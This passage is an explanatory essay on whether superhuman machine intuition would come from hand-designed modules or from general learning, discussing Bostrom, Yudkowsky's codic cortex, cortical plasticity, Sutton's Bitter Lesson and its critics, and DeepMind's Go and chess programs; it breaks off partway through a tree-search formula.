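# Hand-designed modules or general learning: which could give machines superhuman intuition?

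## What would it mean for a machine to have better intuition than people?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of machine ability at which a system greatly outperforms the best human minds across most intellectual fields. Writers on the subject disagree about how a machine could reach it. Two possible routes are speed, since chips run millions of times faster than neurons, and number, since software is easy to copy. A less familiar argument is that a machine could be better suited to some subjects than the human brain is. People can take in a room at a glance because a large part of the brain is devoted mainly to vision, but they can't take in a ten-dimensional shape, the workings of a folded protein, or a hundred thousand lines of code that way. According to this argument, a machine whose internal structure suited those things as well as human vision suits rooms would be qualitatively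 better than people at understanding them, even if it ran no faster than they do.

A representation is the internal form in which a brain or an artificial network encodes its input, and it makes some questions easy to answer and others hard. For example, the decimal number 1,240 ends in a zero, so it is easy to see that it is divisible by ten, but checking whether it is divisible by eight takes some arithmetic. In binary the same number is 10011011000, and the three zeros at the end show that it is divisible by eight, but divisibility by ten is no longer obvious. Intuition, in this argument, is whatever a system can judge at once from its representation, without searching through possibilities, reasoning in writing or using outside tools. Better intuition then requires better representations, which designers might build into a machine or a general network might learn with enough data and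 computation.

### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and finish a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence pools many smaller minds, as firms and scientific communities already do on a modest scale, and it does best on work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, and it need not be better or faster at the tasks people already manage.

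The words "in practice" matter because Bostrom separates what a mind can do directly from what it can do by first building something smarter. Any of the three forms could in time build the other two, so all three can do the same things indirectly. The claim about quality concerns what a mind can do directly, on problems with so many interlocking parts that no committee can split them up and check each piece separately.

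Nobody has met a mind with better intuition than people, so Bostrom argues by analogy. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, and chimpanzees and dolphins stay far behind people even after intensive training. Neither computing power nor organisation seems to explain the gap, and Bostrom attributes much of it to particular features of the human brain's architecture. His other analogy is with people who have congenital amusia, who cannot hum or recognise a simple tune but are normal in most other respects. If a gap in the brain's circuitry can remove musical ability and leave most other abilities intact, then perhaps ordinary people also have gaps, for talents that no human has ever had.

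Seeing takes an enormous amount of computation, but it feels easier than textbook geometry because the brain has dedicated machinery for it. Bostrom's list of software advantages open to digital minds includes the same kind of dedicated support for engineering, programming and business strategy, which people have to do with slow general-purpose thought.

These analogies make it plausible that minds can differ in kind, but they are much less useful for showing what causes the difference. A human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's, so someone who believes in scale can attribute the difference to more of the same tissue, but then has to explain the elephant, whose brain is larger than ours. Quality also has no unit. One can imagine a mind ten times as fast, but *Superintelligence 5* remarks that it is not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a given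 factor.

### A sense for source code

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had earlier made a more concrete proposal. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he suggested giving an AI sensory modalities that no animal has. By a modality he meant a whole perceptual system like vision, with layers of feature detectors that each work on what the layer below has extracted. He named three that might suit a primitive AI, in rising order of difficulty: one for billiard balls obeying Newton's laws, one for a 100 by 100 Go board, and one for program code, which he called a "codic cortex". Human programmers have no such sense for code, he wrote, and are "stuck with abstract reasoning plus compilers". He proposed that programmers design these modalities by hand, which the makers of later code-writing models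 did not do.

*What is a codic cortex?*, a mailing-list post (Yudkowsky, 2000), describes how a module for perceiving code would work. A person reading a tic-tac-toe program goes line by line, recalls what each line should do, and builds up to conditionals, recursion and a search tree. Unless the program is tiny, the reader soon loses track and starts reasoning about what the code is supposed to do instead of about the code itself. The module would take in all the code together, up to the limits of working memory, and would register low-level features first. A line that uses a memory address without checking that the address points to anything would be one such feature, as basic to the module as an edge in a picture. The module would then register mid-level features, and finally high-level ones such as "modularity" and perhaps even something like elegance. Yudkowsky suggests a crude way to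 produce such percepts, which is to run each line on, say, a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, and keep the blurred statistical picture of what the line does.

He drew a firm boundary between this kind of perception and thinking. The codic cortex sees code but does not write it. Someone looking at a knife perceives an edge before thinking about what sharpness is good for, and the module could similarly register that a program is modular without having modularity as a goal. Goals, plans and even the concept of tic-tac-toe belong to higher levels. The 2002 paper has five levels: code, modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Seeing two butterflies as members of one category happens at the concept level, while seeing a chess pawn as the same pawn after someone tilts it happens in the modality.

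The pawn example illustrates the central idea, that modalities are about "invariants and not just regularities". Yudkowsky explained this using the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on colour. The surfaces of natural objects differ in how they reflect light along roughly five to seven dimensions, so an eye that captured every regularity of surfaces would need at least five kinds of colour receptor, but the human eye has three. Natural daylight varies along only three dimensions (light to dark, yellow to blue, red to green), according to 622 measurements taken in different weather and at different hours. Three channels are just enough to correct for the lighting, so people see the same apple as the same colour at noon and at sunset, though they miss some real differences between surfaces.

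For code, the design question is what a module must extract so that two versions of one algorithm look alike. His example is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One program can compute it by calling itself repeatedly, another by running a loop. The two texts may share almost nothing, but the module should see them as the same algorithm, just as it should see a pawn from two angles as the same piece.

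Code is harder to treat this way than visual scenes are. Vision can safely discard the small differences between one square foot of painted wall and the next, but a single wrong character can break a working program. It is also a theorem that no procedure can decide, for every possible pair of programs, whether they compute the same thing. Yudkowsky granted that most small changes to human-written code cause a crash and that this made the module very hard to design. But he argued that a module that handled every possible program equally well would probably be extracting the wrong information, since human vision, beyond the rods and cones, works only on the orderly patterns found in the world and fails on arbitrary patterns of dots. This is a good answer to the theorem, but it helps less with bugs, because people introduce those by accident into ordinary programs.

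### From brain regions to machine modules

Both proposals rest on an inference from human brains, which have regions that specialise in faces, speech, space and so on. People are faster and better at tasks for which they have such a region. These specialisations evolved to suit hunter-gatherers, but an AI's designers could choose different ones. Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, gave a reason to expect specialised modules to outperform general learning. A problem posed in full generality has infinitely many candidate solutions, and a learner with no predisposition struggles to find a good one. Efficient methods exploit the regularities of their own domain, which is why computer scientists can often solve special cases of problems that are intractable in general. Sotala concluded that a mind able to design its own modules might eventually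 outperform biological minds in any domain, even without faster hardware.

A critic could object that the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, may have no deep specialisation to copy. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle held that all of it runs one common algorithm. On this view, according to *How uniform is the neocortex?*, genes determine how the regions connect, and the tissue does the same thing everywhere. Vision would then be what the general algorithm produces when its input comes from the eyes.

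The best-known evidence comes from ferrets. Surgeons diverted nerve fibres from the retinas of newborn animals into the part of the thalamus (the brain's relay station) that normally passes sound to the auditory cortex. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, reported that cells in the rewired auditory cortex responded to visual stimuli and had formed orientation modules, clusters of cells that prefer edges at the same angle and are typical of visual cortex. Some cells also responded selectively to the direction of movement, according to the review *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging*, although the thalamic relay kept its normal cellular layout. In a follow-up experiment, trained ferrets could tell lights from sounds while relying mainly on the rewired route. When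 the experimenters destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals became much worse at detecting light on that side.

People blind from birth provide a human counterpart. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews brain-imaging studies showing that their occipital cortex, which handles vision in sighted people, responds to spoken language, and more strongly when the grammar is complex. It also responds to mental arithmetic, and the response varies with the difficulty of the problem. Blind people with stronger occipital responses also do better on tasks that test syntax. These findings would be surprising if evolution had fixed the region's function.

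Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that a piece of cortex cannot take on an unrelated function at any stage of life, including infancy. To prove them wrong, an experiment would have to show a new input to an area, a new computation there, and a new behaviour that depends on that computation. The ferret experiments do not meet the behavioural criterion, because the ferrets only had to detect a light, which takes generic signal detection and does not use the orientation map. The ferrets' sight was also worse than normal, as philosophers have stressed and *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* accepts. Makin and Krakauer suspect that in blind people the brain amplifies existing inputs and capacities. Xiao and colleagues find the strict criteria reasonable but doubt this explanation, because amplifying old inputs does not seem enough to account for responses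 that track the task and its difficulty. They also report, in support of the conservative view, that the connections between visual areas keep the layout of a map of the visual field even in people born without eyes.

Neither extreme fits this evidence well. Genes set a wiring plan that survives the loss of an entire sense, but within that plan the input strongly influences what the tissue does. Even Makin and Krakauer accept that the rewired auditory cortex performs some computation that doesn't depend on which sense supplies the input.

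The dispute matters less for machines than it first appears, because the inference combines two claims, that specialised representations beat general-purpose ones and that somebody has to design them in advance. The ferret experiments cast doubt on only the second, since orientation modules are specialised representations however they arise. Sotala anticipated this, stressing that a module in the functional sense need not be innate or confined to one part of the brain. So the biology offers some support for the value of native representations but leaves open where they come from.

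### Building it in, or learning it

Machine learning describes the same choice in terms of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning system prefer some rules over others before it has seen the data. A system needs such a preference because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules, just as infinitely many curves pass through the same ten points on a graph. A program that fits only straight lines has a strong inductive bias. Every learner has some, including the supposedly general ones, and the practical question is how much of it should come from what people know about the domain.

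This kind of bias is built-in structure. It is often a domain module, a component that engineers design for one kind of data or problem, such as the geometry of proteins. An encoder turns raw input, such as pixels or characters, into vectors, the lists of numbers that the rest of the model works on. Encoders range from elaborate, purpose-built systems to a single layer of multiplication. A general architecture, by contrast, is a network design that engineers use with little change across many domains. The main example is the standard transformer, which most language models use. It repeatedly mixes information between positions in a sequence of vectors, whether the vectors stand for words, patches of an image or moves in a game. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the best-known case for staying close to general designs.

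One kind of built-in structure has an exact definition. Let x be an input, f the function that a network computes, and g a transformation such as a rotation. The function is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every input and every transformation in the chosen family. Rotating the input and then computing gives the same result as computing first and then rotating the answer. (Strictly, the g on the right is the matching action on outputs, which may look different from the action on inputs.)

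A molecule of two atoms illustrates the rule. Suppose the bond is a spring with natural length 1 and stiffness 10, in any convenient units. Atom A is at (0, 0) and atom B is at (1.2, 0), so the bond is stretched by 0.2 and its energy is ½ × 10 × 0.2² = 0.2. The spring pulls B towards A with strength 10 × 0.2 = 2, so the force on B is (−2, 0) and the force on A is (2, 0). Now suppose the whole molecule makes a quarter-turn anticlockwise, which sends every point (x, y) to (−y, x). Atom B moves to (0, 1.2). The atoms are as far apart as before, so the energy is still 0.2. The force on B is now (0, −2), which is the old force (−2, 0) after the same quarter-turn. Forces are therefore equivariant under rotation, while energy is invariant, the special case of equivariance in which the transformation leaves the output unchanged.

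An equivariant network obeys the rule by construction, before any training, while an unconstrained model has to learn it. If every molecule in the unconstrained model's training data lies along the horizontal axis, the data doesn't determine what it should predict for an upright one. Engineers usually address this with data augmentation, adding rotated copies of the examples so that the network can learn the symmetry. Yudkowsky's two Fibonacci programs call for the same general type of invariance, but it is harder to specify. A physicist can write down every rotation in a line of algebra, but nobody has a comparable list of all the ways to rewrite a program while keeping the algorithm the same.

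### What the advantage would have to deliver

According to these arguments taken together, a machine with better intuition than people would judge immediately, follow the structure of the domain closely, work in fields where people have no native sense, and carry its intuition over to unfamiliar cases. A machine could well have some of these abilities and lack others.

A machine's advantage over people counts as better intuition only if its answers are immediate. Vision feels effortless because the answer arrives without deliberation. Yudkowsky pointed out that neurons signal at most about 200 times a second, so whatever a person does in under a second takes fewer than 200 sequential steps, however many cells work in parallel. A fair counterpart in a neural network is a single pass from input to output, through a fixed number of layers. A program that examines millions of continuations before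 it moves may play superbly, but its play is little evidence of good intuition until someone measures how well it plays without the search.

Fidelity means that the system's answers change when, and only when, the domain requires it. If a molecule is rotated, the predicted forces should rotate with it, but the predicted energy should stay the same. The system should interpret two versions of an algorithm the same way unless one of them has a bug. Perfect fidelity is too much to expect, since even human vision, which is reliable on ordinary scenes, is fooled by contrived optical illusions.

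A machine with better intuition than people would have intuitions about subjects that people's intuition handles poorly, rather than just faster ones. Recognising faces better than people do would be impressive, but it would not show this wider reach. Yudkowsky argued that Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, had no chess cortex. He had a visual cortex, and had formed extremely powerful concepts about what it represented. People are good at using a sense for a new purpose in this way, so the machine's advantage should appear where this works badly, in spaces of many dimensions, among atoms or inside large programs.

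Transfer is the hardest of the four to establish. Chess players have files that store the correct result for every position with seven pieces or fewer. Lookup is immediate, the answers follow the rules perfectly, and some of the wins make no sense to grandmasters, but the files are useless for positions with eight pieces. Yudkowsky similarly complained that Deep Blue extracted features only from individual boards, not from the tree of possibilities as a whole, so it missed patterns that recurred across the tree. He also refused to call a spreadsheet a budgetary cortex because, although it represents budgets very well, nothing in it supports forming new concepts. Ideally, a machine would have a world model, an internal account of how a domain works that supports new predictions as well as familiar ones. But Yudkowsky's own reasoning about vision implies that no modality copes with everything,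 so a fair test would use new cases that still belong to the domain, such as a molecule no chemist has made or a working program in a style new to the machine, but not a random string of characters.

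## What does the bitter lesson claim, and what do its critics answer?

Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. If he is right, designing a codic cortex by hand is a poor way to give a machine a native sense for code, even if it works at first. The essay is short and informal, and people often cite it for claims that Sutton did not make.

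### The argument in steps

Sutton begins with the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. During a project of a few years the researcher's computer stays roughly the same, and one of the only ways to improve a program on a fixed computer is to put in more of what people know about the problem. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and a program that can use it gets better without anyone understanding the problem better. In steps, the argument is:

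1. Computation keeps getting much cheaper.
2. Knowledge that researchers build into a system helps at first, but the gains level off, and the knowledge can even hold back further progress.
3. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.
4. In practice, researchers commit themselves to one approach or the other.
5. So in the long run, systems that rely on search and learning overtake systems that rely on built-in knowledge.

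Without step 4, a researcher could use both approaches. Sutton accepts that they need not conflict, but he thinks they usually do. Work on one takes time from the other, researchers grow attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

His evidence is historical. In chess, Deep Blue won in 1997 by searching deeply, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, statistical models that did much more computation beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers used to write programs that looked for features they had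 chosen, such as edges and cylinders, but networks that learned their features from data later did much better.

The chess example is less clear-cut than Sutton makes it sound. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, points out that Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second but judged them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One feature, critical in the second game of the 1997 match, gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by a pawn if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn. Nielsen guesses that the methods of AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess from self-play with no hand-made features, would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. The history still fits Sutton's pattern, since he says that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. But Sutton gives no date for the "ultimately" in his conclusion, so a hybrid that wins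 today never counts against it. Nielsen also mentions factoring large whole numbers, a problem Sutton leaves out, where better algorithms from human mathematicians have contributed far more than faster chips.

Sutton advises researchers to build in only "meta-methods", meaning methods for discovering and capturing complexity, and to leave out what people have already discovered. Under this advice, a chess program would include a procedure for learning from self-play but no rules about rooks and pawns. He argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex because the world is. The things he would leave out include simple ways of thinking about space, objects, other agents and symmetries.

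### Three claims that people run together

People use the phrase "bitter lesson" for at least three claims: that methods with built-in human knowledge lose in the long run, that general networks learn whatever representation a domain needs, and that architecture does not matter.

Sutton plainly claims that built-in knowledge loses. His claim about representations is weaker. He says that search and learning can find good approximations to the world's complexity, but he doesn't promise that any particular network will find them or say how much data it would need.

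Sutton does not claim that architecture is unimportant. Somebody has to design the meta-methods, and the networks in his own vision example keep "certain kinds of invariances" and convolution, which applies the same small filter at every place in an image. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* accurately describes these networks as making far fewer assumptions about vision than older methods did, but they still make some. Convolution even builds in a symmetry, since it treats a shifted pattern as the same pattern. Sutton's essay lists symmetries among the things to leave out and doesn't resolve this tension.

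Different evidence bears on each claim. A hand-built module that kept its lead while computation grew a thousandfold would count against Sutton's main claim. A general network that failed to find a good representation from a small dataset would not count against it, and neither would a new architecture that learned much faster than the old one.

### Brooks: the human work moves elsewhere

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection is that general methods still need human ingenuity, but for different tasks: people design a network for each problem, choose how to train it, and collect and label the data. He gives the example of a self-driving car network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red, and their vision corrects for the lighting.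 The network had no such correction and had not learned one from tens of millions of training images. Engineers could add more labelled images, but Brooks regards that as another way of building in the same knowledge.

He is right about labels, which contain exactly the knowledge that labellers want the network to have. His point is weaker for network design. Choosing the number of layers takes skill but no knowledge of road signs, and the same design may work for tumours or handwriting, whereas a component that corrects colours helps only with colour. Sutton cares about this difference in how widely a design applies.

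Brooks also objects to the cost. Only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, against 20 for a human brain. Some chip designers also reported that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty, which goes against step 1 of Sutton's argument. Nielsen also expected the improvement to slow, but he guessed that computation per unit of cost could still grow by a factor of a million or more over a few decades, mainly through specialised chips and stacking circuits in layers. Brooks concludes that researchers should count the total cost of a solution. That is good advice for anyone building a small battery-powered robot, but the argument about superhuman intuition concerns the best judgement a machine could have, and a company may be willing to pay a great deal for that.

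### Welling: data can run out

Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, objected that Sutton had discussed computation and neglected data. As Clark (2019) reports in *Import AI 143*, Welling argued that people with enough data need not impose much inductive bias of their own, but that without enough data they have to fill the gaps with human knowledge. He called the principle behind this, the bias-variance trade-off, the most fundamental lesson of machine learning. For squared error, a learner's expected error on new cases splits into three parts:

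expected error = bias² + variance + noise

"Bias" here means statistical bias, the systematic error that remains after averaging the learner's answers over many possible training sets. It differs from inductive bias, although a mistaken inductive bias causes it. Variance measures how much the learner's answers change from one training set to another, and noise is the part of the error that nobody could predict.

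In an invented example of this trade-off, which ignores noise, a constrained learner has an expected error of 1 + 10/n after n examples, while a flexible one has 100/n. With 10 examples, the constrained learner's error is 2 and the flexible learner's is 10. With 90 examples, both errors are about 1.1. With 1,000 examples, the flexible learner's error is 0.1, but the constrained learner's remains just above 1 because its built-in assumption is slightly wrong. This is the plateau that Sutton describes. If the assumption were exactly right, the 1 would disappear and the constrained learner would have the lower error at every n, although the gap would shrink towards zero.

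In this simple picture, built-in knowledge causes a plateau only when it is wrong. Rules of thumb about rooks are always slightly wrong, while the rotational symmetry of molecules is, as far as physicists know, exact. According to *AI's real bottleneck isn't software, it's materials*, Welling later warned that any inductive bias that is not perfectly correct limits what a model can do. He added that even a correct constraint can make training harder, so showing the network many rotated examples sometimes works better. In Latent Space's *Searching the Space of All Possible Materials*, he mentions protein folding and the prediction of forces between atoms as successes of AI in science that had something to do with symmetry.

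Nielsen quotes two physicists and machine-learning researchers who share this view. Kyle Cranmer says some problems in lattice field theory, a way of calculating how subatomic particles behave, are almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning until researchers enforce the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, suggests the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Program code has no short list of symmetries, so by that standard it is a good candidate for general learning.

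How much Welling's objection matters depends on whether computation can produce more data. In Go it can, because a program can play itself as often as the computer allows. For driving it mostly can't, and Welling used self-driving cars as his example of a problem that needs stronger assumptions, such as the physics of the world. He expected models of how the data arises to help a system generalise to situations missing from its training data, and he thought general AI would need reinforcement learning that uses a model of the world. *Headroom for AI development* lists other cases where data is hard to get, including robot demonstrations, adapting a model to one person, and a translator that meets a new language. Welling still holds this position, and in TWIML AI's *Why the Next AI Breakthrough May Come from Physics with Max Welling* (2026), he argues that physics may supply some of the ideas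 for the next generation of AI systems.

### Marcus: even AlphaZero had built-in structure

The psychologist Gary Marcus had defended built-in structure a year before Sutton's essay. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be tiny. DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely from self-play, as starting from a blank slate. Marcus listed what its programmers had put in: the rules and layout of the board, convolutional layers, a procedure that exploited the board's rotations and reflections, and tree search, which explores possible moves and replies. When DeepMind moved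 on to chess with AlphaZero, it left out the procedure for rotations and reflections, since a rotated chess position means something different. Marcus presumes that people made that choice using their knowledge of the games.

Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind program for Atari video games, which had no tree search and received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. He suspected that the Atari program would fail at Go, and inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its extra structure. This is plausible, but he had no result to cite. The two programs also differed in several ways, so even a failure would not have shown which part of the structure mattered.

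Both sides can accept the list. They disagree mostly about tree search, which Marcus counts as innate structure and Sutton recommends as one of two general methods. Without tree search, the list contains only the rules, which define the task, and a few assumptions about patterns on a board. The programmers put in none of the strategy that people had worked out over centuries.

Marcus also expected that handling both Atari and board games would take more innate machinery than either program had. DeepMind's later MuZero counts against this. Nielsen notes that it learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without hand-made features, although DeepMind had to train it on each game separately. Marcus thought it likely that language understanding would need built-in operations on syntactic trees, the branching structures that linguists use to describe sentences. Standard transformers have become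 very good at language without such a component. Marcus admitted that his case for adding structure was weaker than his case against the blank slate, because nobody had searched systematically for innate knowledge that helps across many problems.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

Developers of language models have often used the bitter lesson essay to justify making the models larger. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that the models are the triumph for the bitter lesson that they appear to be. He agreed that they use massive computation, but said that they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. Brooks had made a similar point in 2019, when he said that human knowledge moves into the training data. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language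 models, which he says would be one more instance of the bitter lesson.

Sutton's deeper complaint is that a language model learns what a person would say, while a world model would predict what will happen. He argues that a language model has no goal in the world, so it cannot find out during normal use whether it said the right thing. Patel replied that text could give a model a good starting point for learning by trial and error, and that language models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can aim to find a proof and can compute what follows from its assumptions, whereas facts about the physical world have to come from experience.

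Sutton accepted that people can always start with human knowledge and add scalable methods later, but said that in practice this has always turned out badly, because they become locked into relying on that knowledge. Go fits his description. DeepMind's earlier Go programs learned partly from human games, and AlphaGo Zero beat them after learning without those games. Mathematics fits it less well, since human text helped language models reach the stage where trial and error could improve them. Patel later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects language models to reach general intelligence first, and the successors they build to follow Sutton's vision.

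Sutton also said that gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network to reduce its errors, will solve the problems in the training data but does nothing to make the network generalise well to new ones. He thinks networks generalise well when researchers have tried different things until they found a representation that transferred. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that general networks will learn whatever representation a domain needs, and it makes the researchers' choice of design very important. Sutton called the bitter lesson an empirical observation about seventy years of history, which need not hold for the next seventy.

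### Hanson and Yudkowsky on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had already argued about a related question, whether general intelligence needs many special parts. They had also long disagreed about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky (2017) recalls in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that Hanson doubted architecture mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge of each domain and special-purpose components, which he expected many companies to build and trade.

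Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence against this. Its designers replaced the earlier program's two networks with one and discarded all human knowledge of Go strategy, and the program became stronger. If Hanson's view were right, that knowledge should have been a barrier to rapid progress, and one laboratory should not have got so far ahead without components from other companies. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn from self-play, and that AlphaGo Zero is clearly not a general intelligence. He still thought a narrow system could provide evidence about how far a simple design can go. But he described the program as built entirely from neural networks, which leaves out the tree search that Marcus emphasised.

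Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman performance, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most real software combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and he expected general intelligence to do the same, so he learned very little from one tool's success at one task. He wanted evidence about the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad, such as the human brain. In the discussion that followed, a reader who found Hanson more convincing said that a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform would favour Yudkowsky, as would a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex.

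Neuroscience has not produced that consensus, as the dispute over the rewired ferrets shows, but AI has provided more evidence. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, concludes that Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, because modern systems don't need its contents. It also reports that Hanson had retreated at least somewhat by 2011. Language models are closer than a Go program to the test Hanson proposed, because one network design handles many subjects. His expectation of many special components has done badly on that test so far, but his emphasis on accumulated knowledge has done better, because language models get most of their knowledge from human writing.

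In 2002, Yudkowsky wanted programmers to design a sense for the Go board by hand. He too changed his mind, saying in a later discussion with Ngo that events like AlphaZero had shifted his views a lot.

### Why every learner has a bias

Marcus cites David Wolpert's No Free Lunch theorem, a general version of the following result. Suppose a lamp depends on two switches in some unknown way. The switches have four settings, and the lamp can be on or off for each, so 2⁴ = 16 rules are possible. After someone has tried three settings, two rules remain, and they give different results for the fourth. Averaged over all 16 rules, every method of guessing whether the lamp is on at the fourth setting is right exactly half the time. A learner can do better than chance only if some rules are more likely than others and the learner favours the likely ones.

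The standard transformer has such preferences too. Its central operation, attention, takes a vector xⱼ for each position in a sequence and computes a new vector for position i as a weighted average:

yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ V xⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(Qxᵢ · Kxⱼ / √d)

The weights for each i add up to 1, and d is the length of the vectors being compared. Training sets the matrices Q, K and V, but the designers fix the form of the calculation. The calculation uses the same matrices at every position, so what the network learns at one position also applies at others. Comparisons between pairs of positions determine how information moves between them.

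Shuffling the input vectors shuffles the outputs in the same way, so attention is exactly equivariant under reordering. On its own, attention would give "dog" the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Because meaning in language depends on word order, designers add information about position. In most language models, they also stop each word from using the words that come after it.

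These assumptions are much broader than a rule about rooks, but they are still assumptions, and some researchers think networks need more of them. *Inductive biases for deep learning of higher-level cognition* hypothesizes that deep learning succeeded partly because of its inductive biases and needs more to cope with situations unlike its training data. Choosing them is difficult because, as a reader commented under Brooks's essay, the built-in knowledge has to exclude wrong solutions without excluding right ones.

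The useful questions are therefore how much structure a system should have, how specific that structure should be, and who should supply it. The rook rule applies only to chess. Convolution suits any grid where a pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears, and attention can work on almost any data that can be split into pieces. People designed all three, but not everything that systems using them learned. AlphaGo Zero learned Go strategy from its own games, while language models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote.

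## Where did superhuman judgement in chess and Go come from?

Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind built a series of game-playing programs, each with less human knowledge than the last. It first removed human games and hand-made features, and later stopped giving the search the rules. The programs still became stronger or could play a wider range of games. Other developers have since added structure back to similar programs and measured the gains. Chess and Go therefore offer unusually direct evidence about where good judgement comes from.

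In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling every empty point next to it. Before AlphaGo, the best programs played only at the level of strong amateurs.

### What DeepMind removed and what it kept

The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016 had two networks. A policy network gave each possible move a probability, and a value network estimated who would win. The policy network began by learning to predict human moves, and the program's inputs included human-designed features. To help judge a position, the program also played it out quickly to the end, choosing moves partly by using hand-made patterns.

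*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. It started from random play, and its only input was the stones on the board and their recent history. It used one network where earlier versions had used two. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, running on 4 of Google's specialised chips while the older version used 48.

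An intermediate program, AlphaGo Master, gives some idea of how useful the human knowledge was. It had the same network design and search method as AlphaGo Zero, but it kept the hand-made features and quick play-outs and started by learning from human games. Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, then lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. The match doesn't show which piece of human knowledge held Master back. In a more controlled comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network on human expert games. The copy played better at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours, even though the copy remained better at predicting human experts' moves.

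AlphaGo Zero still had the built-in structure that Marcus listed: the rules, convolution, the board's rotations and reflections, and tree search. The programmers also presented every position from the point of view of the player about to move, so the network did not have to learn to play Black and White separately.

Two general-purpose changes to network design, neither containing any knowledge of Go, also made a large difference. Silver and colleagues trained several networks on the same set of self-play games and compared them in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Replacing the old convolutional design with a residual network, a type from image recognition that has shortcuts between layers, added over 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

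AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) contrasts it with earlier chess engines, which would take a lot of work to adapt to other problems. AlphaZero did not use rotations and reflections of the board. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess engine, it won 28 games and drew 72.

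MuZero then removed the rules from the search. Its network learned to predict how an internal summary of the position would change after each move, and the program searched through these predictions instead of real positions. It still received the list of legal moves for the position on the board, and the real rules still determined who won its training games. Every program from AlphaGo to MuZero used tree search and convolution.

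### How self-play trains a network

For a position s, AlphaGo Zero's network f calculates

(p, v) = f(s)

where p is a list of probabilities for the possible moves and v is a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The program then runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations in many short simulations. At each step, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of Q + U, where

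U is proportional to P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

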